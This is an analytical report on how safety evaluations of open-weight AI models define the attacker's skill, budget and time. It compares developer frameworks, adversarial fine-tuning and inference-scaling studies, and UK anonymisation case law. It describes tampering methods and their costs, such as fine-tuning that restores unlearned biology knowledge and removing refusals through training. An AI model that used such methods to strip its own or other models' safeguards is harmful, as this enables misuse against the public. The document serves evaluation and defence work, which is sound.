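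The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its appendix on model evaluations calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what misusers could realistically achieve. These two demands can conflict, because state-of-the-art elicitation may be well beyond a lone amateur, while a well-funded group may have techniques or data that the evaluators lack. If the scenario involves only amateurs, an evaluator could argue that a weaker test is more accurate. The appendix also suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can work on it for years.

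AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards institute, warns that it is hard to simulate a real attacker. It leaves developers to describe the threat actors relevant to each kind of misuse and to design tests with those actors in mind. A developer could write a full attacker specification under this guidance, but could also write a vague description and still say that it had followed the draft.

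| Document | Who is the attacker? | Skill | Money or computing power | Time | Does the attacker fine-tune? | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | "Realistic attackers"; "a moderately resourced group" | Expert prompting | No figure; no large custom infrastructure | Not stated | Yes, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | The budget and the number of attempts |
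| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team | Undergraduate science degree; recent PhDs | "Millions of dollars" for the team | Not stated | No testing requirement | How hard testers must try |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Threat actors at the high end of what is expected | Novice or expert, depending on the threshold | No figure | Not stated | Yes, if the weights will be public | Where the high end lies |
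| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low- to medium-resourced actors, for the first weapons threshold | Not stated | "Low to medium", with no figure | Not stated | Scaffolding and "other augmentations" | What counts as medium |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Realistic misusers in each scenario | Whatever they could realistically manage | No figure | 20 business days suggested, for evaluators only | Yes, as one elicitation technique | What to do when realistic and state of the art differ |
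| NIST AI 800-1, 2025 draft | Actors whom the developer describes | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides | Depends on the access the release gives | Any minimum attacker |

None of these documents gives a figure for an attacker's fine-tuning budget. The "millions of dollars" in Anthropic's policy is for a whole weapons programme, so a tester would still have to decide how much of it the attacker would spend on the model.

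One reason may be that researchers have not agreed on how to measure attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks on a model's weights in tokens (the chunks of text used in training), training steps, computing power or general effort, which makes the results of different studies hard to compare. A company could still state its budget in dollars and processor hours, so readers could at least see what it had assumed.

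### Four kinds of attacker for open-weight models

Most of these frameworks come from companies that keep their strongest models behind an interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote it together. The framework sorts the people who might misuse such a model into four groups.

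- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They run the model with existing software and copy published jailbreaks or other ready-made tricks.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use publicly available tools for editing or fine-tuning. One such tool is LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones as they are.
- Professional teams have the engineers to fine-tune the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the complete system.
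- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

This is more useful to a tester than "moderately resourced", because each group comes with a list of things to try. A test that uses only published jailbreaks represents an ordinary user, and one that uses LoRA on a single server represents a skilled developer. But the groups still combine qualities that don't always occur together. The well-resourced actor has money, skill and private data, although a rich group may have no machine-learning engineers. Tse and colleagues also give no prices or time limits, and their four descriptions cover skill with models but not skill in biology or hacking.

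Tse and colleagues describe four attackers and judge a model's capability by the strongest. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and they call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their main reason is that a release reaches all four groups, and the developer cannot choose which of them get access. The weaker groups can also download versions of the model that the stronger ones have altered.

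They also recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models, so that an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower level of capability "as released" than a closed model would. In the invented example, the model scored 20 as released and 60 after $1 million of fine-tuning, against a threshold of 50. An evaluator could apply the worst-case test and compare the 60 with the usual threshold, or compare the 20 with a threshold lowered to allow for fine-tuning. Comparing the 60 with the lowered threshold would allow for the same attacker twice, unless the threshold was lowered for another reason, such as the impossibility of recalling the model. To decide how far to lower the threshold, an evaluator also has to estimate how much fine-tuning adds, which they can hardly do without fine-tuning the model.

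Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026), far too many for a home computer. But Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that customers could also fine-tune it through its developer's own service, Tinker. These customers don't need to own or manage the hardware. So someone who owns few machines isn't always in the weakest group, though the company can still cut off a customer it catches.

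### Which models have developers attacked before release?

Few developers report testing against any of these attackers. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released foundation models in 2025 and picked the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model from that year. They did the count in October 2025, so it excludes models released since.

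The ten models included OpenAI's gpt-oss and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. For six of them, the developer reported choosing or filtering training data for safety, in some cases in only a sentence or two. No developer mentioned training its model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering, which includes fine-tuning and other changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release.

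Casper and colleagues point out that a company may have run tests it didn't report. But outsiders cannot judge an unpublished test, and if a developer reports only how its model behaves as released, they learn only what the model does for an ordinary user. Casper and colleagues also see a risk that, without common tampering tests, developers will add superficial safeguards that improve their scores but are easy for an attacker to remove.

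At least one developer has since published such a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. It also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on the altered versions. The altered versions gave no new uplift on tasks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. The company used the results in deciding to release the weights.

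This test adds to the record, but it represents a limited attacker. Thinking Machines describes training a model to stop refusing and calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", but an attacker could also train the model on biology papers or hacking problems to make it better at the dangerous task itself. The company gives no figures for computing power, time or staff skill, so readers cannot tell which of the four groups the test represents. An outside researcher who produced a more dangerous model could not tell whether a bigger budget or a better method made the difference.

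The account also appeared on 31 July, about two weeks after Inkling's weights went online. The documents available at launch were thin, and Willison found the model card much shorter than those he was used to from American AI companies. Other people can still learn from a safety case published after the release, but they cannot object in time to affect the release decision.

Gpt-oss is the only frontier case unless Inkling also counts, which depends on how "frontier" is defined. Thinking Machines says neither of its models is among the most capable, and its argument for release relies on this. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond the open-weight models people could already download. A developer whose model is clearly stronger than the existing ones could not use the same argument.

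Such models now exist. Amazon (2026) compared its open-weight model Ergo with rival models when it announced Ergo on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, (77.9) and Ergo (74.2) scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). The open models were much weaker on a set of scientific tasks, where Kimi scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Neither benchmark measures danger, but the coding results make it hard to assume that a downloadable model must be well behind closed ones at hacking.

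Z.AI took more care than usual when it released another strong model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. None of the ten reports in the 2025 survey described a staged release like this. But Tse and colleagues do not report that anyone adversarially fine-tuned GLM-5.3 before the weights were published, although their framework, which Z.AI helped write, calls for that test.

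It is less clear which attacker Amazon assumes. Its safety framework requires a risk assessment before each release, and Amazon says it uses "maximal capability assessments" for its Nova models. The word "maximal" suggests that testers look for the most a model can do, which would be a stricter standard than the realistic attacker. But Ergo belongs to a separate family, and its announcement, which is mostly about coding scores, speed and cost, doesn't settle whether Amazon fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

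It is also unclear whether the developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French model Mistral Large 4 ran such tests. This affects other companies' decisions too. A developer may find that its model poses "no added risk" compared with those already available, but that finding is uncertain if nobody has measured what an attacker can get out of the strongest downloadable models.

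## How much does measured danger change with the attacker's budget?

Attackers can spend money on a model in two ways. They can alter it once, usually by fine-tuning, and then reuse or share the altered version. They can also spend more each time they run it, by letting it work longer or try again after a failure. Researchers have tested both kinds of spending, with budgets from under $40 to more than $1 million. The extra money made a large difference in some tests and almost none in others.

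### Attacks that cost tens of dollars

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested the results with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. The original model scored 70 per cent, and the treated versions scored between 24 and 32 per cent. After the most effective tampering attack on each treated version, seven of the eight scored between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth scored only 36 per cent, but the unlearning treatment had also damaged its ability to write fluent text.

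Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. Each step is a small update to the model's weights based on a batch of examples, and attackers can easily run thousands. An evaluator who tested the treated models without fine-tuning them would have concluded that almost none of the knowledge remained.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used to train and run AI models, at a rental cost of less than $36. The Princeton-led team connected an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family to software that let it type commands and read the results. They tested this agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. The main test used 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, and the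 agent solved 58 per cent of them in a single attempt.

The team tested five ways for the agent to improve without outside help: retrying a challenge, taking more steps in each attempt, rewriting its instructions after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, and having the model redesign the procedure it followed. Within the $36 budget, the best of these raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, from 58 per cent to at least 81 per cent, or about eight more of the 36 challenges.

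The higher figure also allows many attempts instead of one, and counts a challenge as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 58 per cent chance of success on every challenge, two attempts would reach 82 per cent (1 − 0.42²). In practice, retries help less than that because some challenges are much harder for the agent than others. The budget covered up to 33 plain retries, or 15 with rewritten instructions, and the rewriting worked better. Much of the gain therefore came from retrying, which a test with a single attempt would miss.

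Repeated attempts only help if the target allows them. An attacker can examine a copied program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. When the agent had only one attempt, the attacker had to improve the agent in advance or let the attempt run longer. Longer attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds of commands, which used about two and a half of the eight hours. Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successes used about seven hours.

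High-school puzzles are much easier than real attacks, and the $36 covers only processor time, not the labour of the researchers who designed the methods and wrote the software. But the methods were simple, and a real attacker could add web browsing or human advice.

Spending $36 is clearly not a disproportionate effort, so an evaluator who borrowed the standard from *Breyer* would have to test attacks with at least that budget. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* makes a similar connection to US negligence law, under which liability can depend on whether a risk was foreseeable. Wei thinks measuring how cheaply people can modify a model may be a better guide to foreseeability than a single score.

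### When the data costs more than the computing

Casper and colleagues doubt that a developer would gain much by making the model harder to alter. They note that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether attackers would struggle to get suitable training data.

The main evidence that resistance is possible comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, instead of teaching a finished model to forget it. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats.

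O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers to restore the knowledge. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. At the Princeton study's price of about $4.50 an hour for each slightly older H100, an attack would cost roughly $150. This is more than Casper and colleagues' "tens of dollars", but most people could still afford it.

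The researchers say this is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect data to be the greater obstacle. Their attack went through its 24,453 documents twice, so a much larger one would probably need new material. The creators of that dataset and its companion tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. The EDPB made a similar point about the cost of re-identification.

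That estimate is uncertain, because nobody has measured how the effort spent on data affects the result. Attackers may also find cheaper sources. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that, in chemistry, fine-tuning closed about 40 per cent of the gap between a weaker open model and a stronger one, and more data brought larger gains.

The filtering also has a weakness that is easy to exploit. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. An additional safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text combined. An attacker may gain little from this, since someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. It is also uncertain whether the resistance would carry over to stronger models. These models were small and weak for their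 size, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions.

### A budget of a million dollars

OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and has a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The attacker also has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

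This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the Princeton price, that much computing would cost more than $9 million, so $1 million would buy about a tenth of it.

The OpenAI team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting model refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. The team then trained two specialised versions, one on biology tasks with a web browser and the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

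The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could browse the web. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the team's estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts. At finding errors in laboratory procedures, it stayed below the expert level of 54 per cent, even though the team had built extra training data for this weakness.

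An attacker with much less than $1 million could probably have achieved a good part of the biology gain, because removing refusals is cheap and the released model could already use a browser, although the extra training improved how it did so. Wallace and colleagues did not repeat the experiment at smaller budgets, so the size of that part is unknown.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology is the one for novices and known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on the other three internal tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released it.

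The cyber training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the difference was within the range of random variation. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated networks that required chaining several steps into a complete attack.

Removing refusals and browsing the web had helped in biology but helped little here. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in those general skills, so specialised training could add little.

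Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve. They fitted a curve to the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how far later attempts repeat earlier failures. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower value means each retry adds less. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. The team thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. Needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

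The team gave several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was small, left out some skills, and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate work to other agents. An attacker might also improve the model somewhat by training it on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

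Their own results cast some doubt on this last possibility. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology sources, but gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. This appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, probably because halving the material still leaves a model plenty to learn from, while the filter in *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all of it. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an attacker will need expensive data just because the developer reports some filtering.

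### What METR asked OpenAI to add

METR reviewed the method before the release, using an early draft and trial results on o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days with obtainable data, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more partly addressed.

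In one of the six recommendations it marked as urgent, METR asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the computing power, machine-learning expertise and data of low-resource actors. METR counts this as done because the published paper describes its attacker. But that attacker has a seven-figure budget and strong training infrastructure, which few people would call low-resource. The paper gives no separate budget for a poorer attacker. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had described.

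METR had also asked for plots of how biology and cybersecurity scores change with spending on running the model. According to METR, OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation, although the paper also plots success on hacking challenges against the number of attempts.

Another urgent request was for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore see how much the scores changed, but not how close they came to the level at which OpenAI would have called the model dangerous.

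### Paying for longer attempts

The studies from 2026 mostly vary what an attacker spends on running a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to raise the usual limits on hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that evaluators normally stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or steps. Older models tended to get stuck early, so the limit rarely affected their scores. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

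AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is just over four and a half doublings, at about five points each. The first doubling takes only 2 million extra tokens, but a similar gain from 50 million would take another 50 million.

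These attempts are still cheap for an attacker. Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, the 367 attempts in the gpt-oss estimate would cost less than $4,000 per challenge. For many attackers, the chance of being caught would matter more than the price. Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat many tasks several times.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for very short runs because they almost never succeed. Allowing longer runs lowers it only up to a point, after which the extra money mostly goes on attempts that have already failed. An attacker who wants many victims would probably choose the run length with the lowest cost per success, while someone with a single valuable target might spend far more.

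A later report, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect in human working time. AISI estimated that the leading models, given 2.5 million tokens, complete 80 per cent of hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same success rate rose to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with less than 30 million tokens.

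Open-weight models have also improved since the gpt-oss study. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, AISI found by July 2026 that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A single-attempt test would probably have recorded Kimi K3 as unable to complete the attack.

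Extra computing does not always improve performance. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. On HealthBench, a test based on conversations about health, AISI also saw every model level off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

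Some of these plateaus may not be real. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a score can stop rising because the tester has capped the number of turns or the running time. An evaluator who sees a flat curve has to check whether the agent could use the extra budget.

### The shape of the curve

In hacking, measured ability keeps rising with spending on longer or repeated attempts, but each further gain of the same size costs more. Fine-tuning is less consistent. It helped the Princeton agent, which started from a fairly weak model, but hardly changed gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained heavily. So an evaluator who spent the whole budget on fine-tuning a strong model could miss most of the danger.

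The biology curve for gpt-oss probably jumps early, when the attacker removes the refusals and adds a browser, and then rises much more slowly. When Wallace and colleagues had the model answer the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve. That fits AISI's explanation, because a model can test an exploit in seconds but can't test a laboratory procedure without a laboratory. An attacker with a laboratory could get that feedback by paying for experiments, but no test of a model on a computer includes their cost.

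If a model never learned the biology, its measured danger might stay low as the attacker's budget grows, until the attacker obtains good data. *Deep Ignorance* shows the early part of this pattern, up to about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Nobody has published results for an attacker who spends tens of thousands of dollars on better material, so how much the danger would then rise, if at all, is a guess.

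The effect of the attacker's budget can also differ between categories of harm within one model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the computing power needed to get past a model's safeguards varied by up to about five times between categories. A budget large enough to get past the safeguards for one category may therefore be too small for another.

A test at one budget cannot distinguish between these shapes. In the invented example from the first section, the model scored 45 after $100 of fine-tuning and 60 after $1 million, with a danger threshold of 50. If the score rises with the logarithm of spending, it gains 3.75 points for each tenfold increase and crosses the threshold at about $2,200. But if further progress depends on a dataset that costs $50,000, the score stays at 45 until the attacker buys it. Both curves match the results at $100 and $1 million, but on the first, the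 model is dangerous in the hands of a hobbyist. A third test at $5,000 would show which curve is right, because the model would score about 51 on the first and 45 on the second.

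## How skilled is the attacker, and whose skills may be combined?

A hobbyist who can pay for $2,200 of fine-tuning must also know how to do it or find someone who does. Likewise, a cheap re-identification technique is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out. British regulators and tribunals have described their imagined attacker's skills in some detail, and statisticians have asked real people to act as the attacker.

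### The motivated intruder

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Recital 26 in its own version of the GDPR. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data, and to ask whether the intruder is likely to succeed.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals in disputes over public information, quoted the ICO's 2012 description of the intruder in *The Information Commissioner v Miller* (2018). The intruder is reasonably competent but starts "without any prior knowledge" of the people in the data. They can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who may know something or advertise for them to come forward. The ICO did not assume that the intruder could hack computers, had specialist equipment or would commit burglary.

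The ICO revised the description in guidance that the law firm Taylor Wessing dates to 28 March 2025. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* still describes the intruder as reasonably competent, and adds AI chatbots to the list of things they may use. The larger change is that, for valuable data such as financial records and confidential files, the ICO now warns that an intruder "may well use specialist knowledge or equipment or resort to criminal acts". Organisations also have to consider what the intruder already knows, because intruders may include stalkers and estranged partners as well as journalists and industrial spies. The ICO is reviewing the guidance in light of a 2025 Act of Parliament, so it may change again.

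The ICO no longer assumes one fixed type of intruder. An evaluator who copied the 2012 version would assume an attacker who can find published jailbreaks and ask for help on a forum but has no training in machine learning. Under the 2025 version, the evaluator would have to assume more skill for models that are more valuable to misuse.

### What the intruder already knows

British tribunals mostly consider the intruder when a public body refuses to release statistics because somebody might recognise a person in them. In *Craigdale*, a 2010 case that the Upper Tribunal cited in *Miller*, Scotland's Court of Session said that judges should consider a determined person with a particular reason to identify someone, as well as the ordinary person in the street. It said that an investigative journalist was a useful model for the determined person.

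In *Miller*, the government had withheld homelessness statistics that described five or fewer households. In a sample of similar data, one council had placed a single household with three children in bed-and-breakfast accommodation. The ICO's barrister argued that a friend or employer who knew about the family's situation could recognise the family in the data and learn that the council had accepted a legal duty to house it. The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded and, according to the law firm Wiggin, considered the chance of identification "so remote as to be negligible". To be sure of a match, the friend would need to know that the family had applied for help several years earlier, what the council had decided and in which quarter, and anyone who knew all that would learn very little from the table.

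The First-tier Tribunal's *James Coombs v The Information Commissioner* (2026) is a harder case. Coombs wanted to study whether the Kent Test, an entrance exam for selective schools, was fair to younger children. He asked Kent County Council for every candidate's date of birth and scores in English, maths and reasoning, excluding any birth date that fewer than five candidates shared. On average, about 45 candidates shared each date, but the council calculated that about 12,500 of the 16,388 combinations of scores and birth dates were unique.

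The ICO supported the council's refusal to release the data. It pointed out that a parent who knew another child's birthday and one of the child's scores might find the only matching row and read off the other scores. The First-tier Tribunal ordered the release anyway. It assumed a motivated intruder with no specialist expertise, no inside knowledge of the family and no willingness to break the law. It considered that a unique row identified nobody unless there was a reliable way to connect it with a real child, and that what one parent had told another was not a means that the public was reasonably likely to use.

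The tribunal used the 2012 intruder, although its judgment came more than a year after the ICO revised its guidance, perhaps because it had to judge the refusal as of 15 November 2024, before the revision. This choice probably decided the case. About 45 children share each birthday, so one known score could often be enough to single out a child, and other parents are the people most likely to look. If the tribunal had allowed the intruder to be another parent, it would have been much harder to call the danger hypothetical.

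The tribunals also disagree about where likelihood enters the test. In the Upper Tribunal's *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack* (2021), Judge Jacobs held that the test is whether somebody can actually be identified, with "no qualification for remoteness, significance or likelihood". The tribunal in *Collette Lloyd v Information Commissioner* later summarised his reasoning as two steps. A judge first asks what information people are reasonably likely to use, including anything a "motivated inquirer" would look for, and then whether that information identifies someone, yes or no. The *Coombs* tribunal instead asked whether identification was reasonably likely in practice. It treated *Spivack* as a First-tier decision that did not bind it, even though the Upper Tribunal had also ruled in the case.

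Judge Jacobs's order of questions would suit a safety evaluation. The evaluator would first use likelihood to choose the attacker's skills and resources, then report what that attacker can do. If the evaluator also discounted the result because such an attacker seemed unlikely, they would be counting the same doubt twice.

### Testing the intruder on a census

The ICO recommended practical tests partly because the Department of Health had lost a court case without having run one. The department had refused to publish small numbers in its abortion statistics, and the High Court ruled against it in 2011. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) explains that the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could be identified was central to the decision.

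The three statisticians worked at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which was about to publish very detailed local tables from the census. The ONS had protected them by swapping some households with similar ones in other areas, so a count of one in a table might describe a family that lived elsewhere. Before publication, the team recruited 18 people to try to identify somebody. Because the data was still secret, all 18 had to be security-cleared ONS staff or contractors.

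Each intruder had about three and a half hours with tables for an area they had chosen, usually because they knew it. They had one laptop for the census tables and another for the internet, a guide to finding people online, and up to £50 for paid websites. The organisers had picked 89 tables they thought especially risky.

The intruders made more than 50 claims to have found someone, and most were wrong. They were right in 61 per cent of claims about themselves or their families and 36 per cent of claims about neighbours. Some failed to find themselves because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form. Claims made with 60 to 79 per cent confidence were right 67 per cent of the time, but those made with at least 80 per cent confidence were right only 47 per cent of the time. The numbers are small, so this drop may be due to chance.

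All but one of the claims were about people the intruder said they knew. The only claim that started from information on the internet was wrong. Personal knowledge therefore helped these intruders far more than searching did. This makes the *Coombs* tribunal's decision to leave out personal knowledge look more doubtful.

The ONS considered the protection sufficient because an intruder could not tell a real match from a false one. Tudor and colleagues still used the results to check and adjust the tables before publication. They also describe an earlier exercise in which students attacked the Ministry of Justice's data on reoffending and matched a record to an offender named on a local news site. The ministry then made the data less detailed.

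The census test probably overstates the public's skill, since ONS staff understand census tables better than most people. It also understates the time available, because a real intruder could spend weeks on the published tables and compare far more of them. An evaluator of AI models faces both problems. Its engineers are usually better at fine-tuning than a typical attacker, but they have to stop at the release date.

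### The most skilled reader who is expected

The EU's Court of Justice has been less inclined to assume an amateur attacker. In *OC v Commission* (2024), it had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. As the EDPB explains in its 2026 guidelines, the Court noted that press releases are by their nature meant for journalists, including investigative journalists who are better at research than the average person. The assessment therefore had to consider at least what those journalists could find out.

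The Court looked at who was supposed to receive the document and included the skilled people among them, so it did not need to estimate how skilled a typical reader was. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its most obvious audience is people who develop and modify models. Under this reasoning, an evaluator could not leave out the ability to fine-tune merely because most users lack it.

### Knowing biology and knowing how to alter a model

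A biological attack that relies on a model could involve someone skilled only in biology, only in altering models, in both, or in neither.

| | Cannot alter a model | Can fine-tune a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Little biology** | Uses the model as released, or a copy that someone else has altered | Can remove refusals, but may struggle to collect good biology data or check the answers |
| **Trained biologist** | Asks better questions and notices mistakes, but meets the model's refusals | Can build specialised training data and judge whether the new model is better |

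Removing refusals takes almost no knowledge of biology. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The attacker does not have to write the examples, because other researchers got the safety-trained model to produce them. Making a model better at biology is harder, since someone has to know which papers and exercises are worth training on.

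Thresholds written for "novices" limit only what the attacker knows about the harmful field. OpenAI and Anthropic specify that the attacker has basic training, but they don't specify who altered the model. An evaluator who takes "novice" to mean a beginner at everything will test the model with its refusals in place, and may report that it offers a novice no help. The same novice could get a great deal of help from a copy if an engineer had already removed its refusals.

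OpenAI avoided this mistake in its tests of gpt-oss. It used a threshold for biology novices and assumed an attacker who was expert at training models. These choices are consistent as long as the expert and the novice can be different people.

One experiment shows what a team with both skills can do. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The work required expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, software to filter the designs, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory testing. A novice with the same models would still have had most of this work to do.

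### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers have also tested how far a model can make up for a novice's lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use the leading AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

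The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent did so (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the group without it. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The secondary results were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

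The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people in either group finished that even doubling the success rate would have added only about five people, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss.

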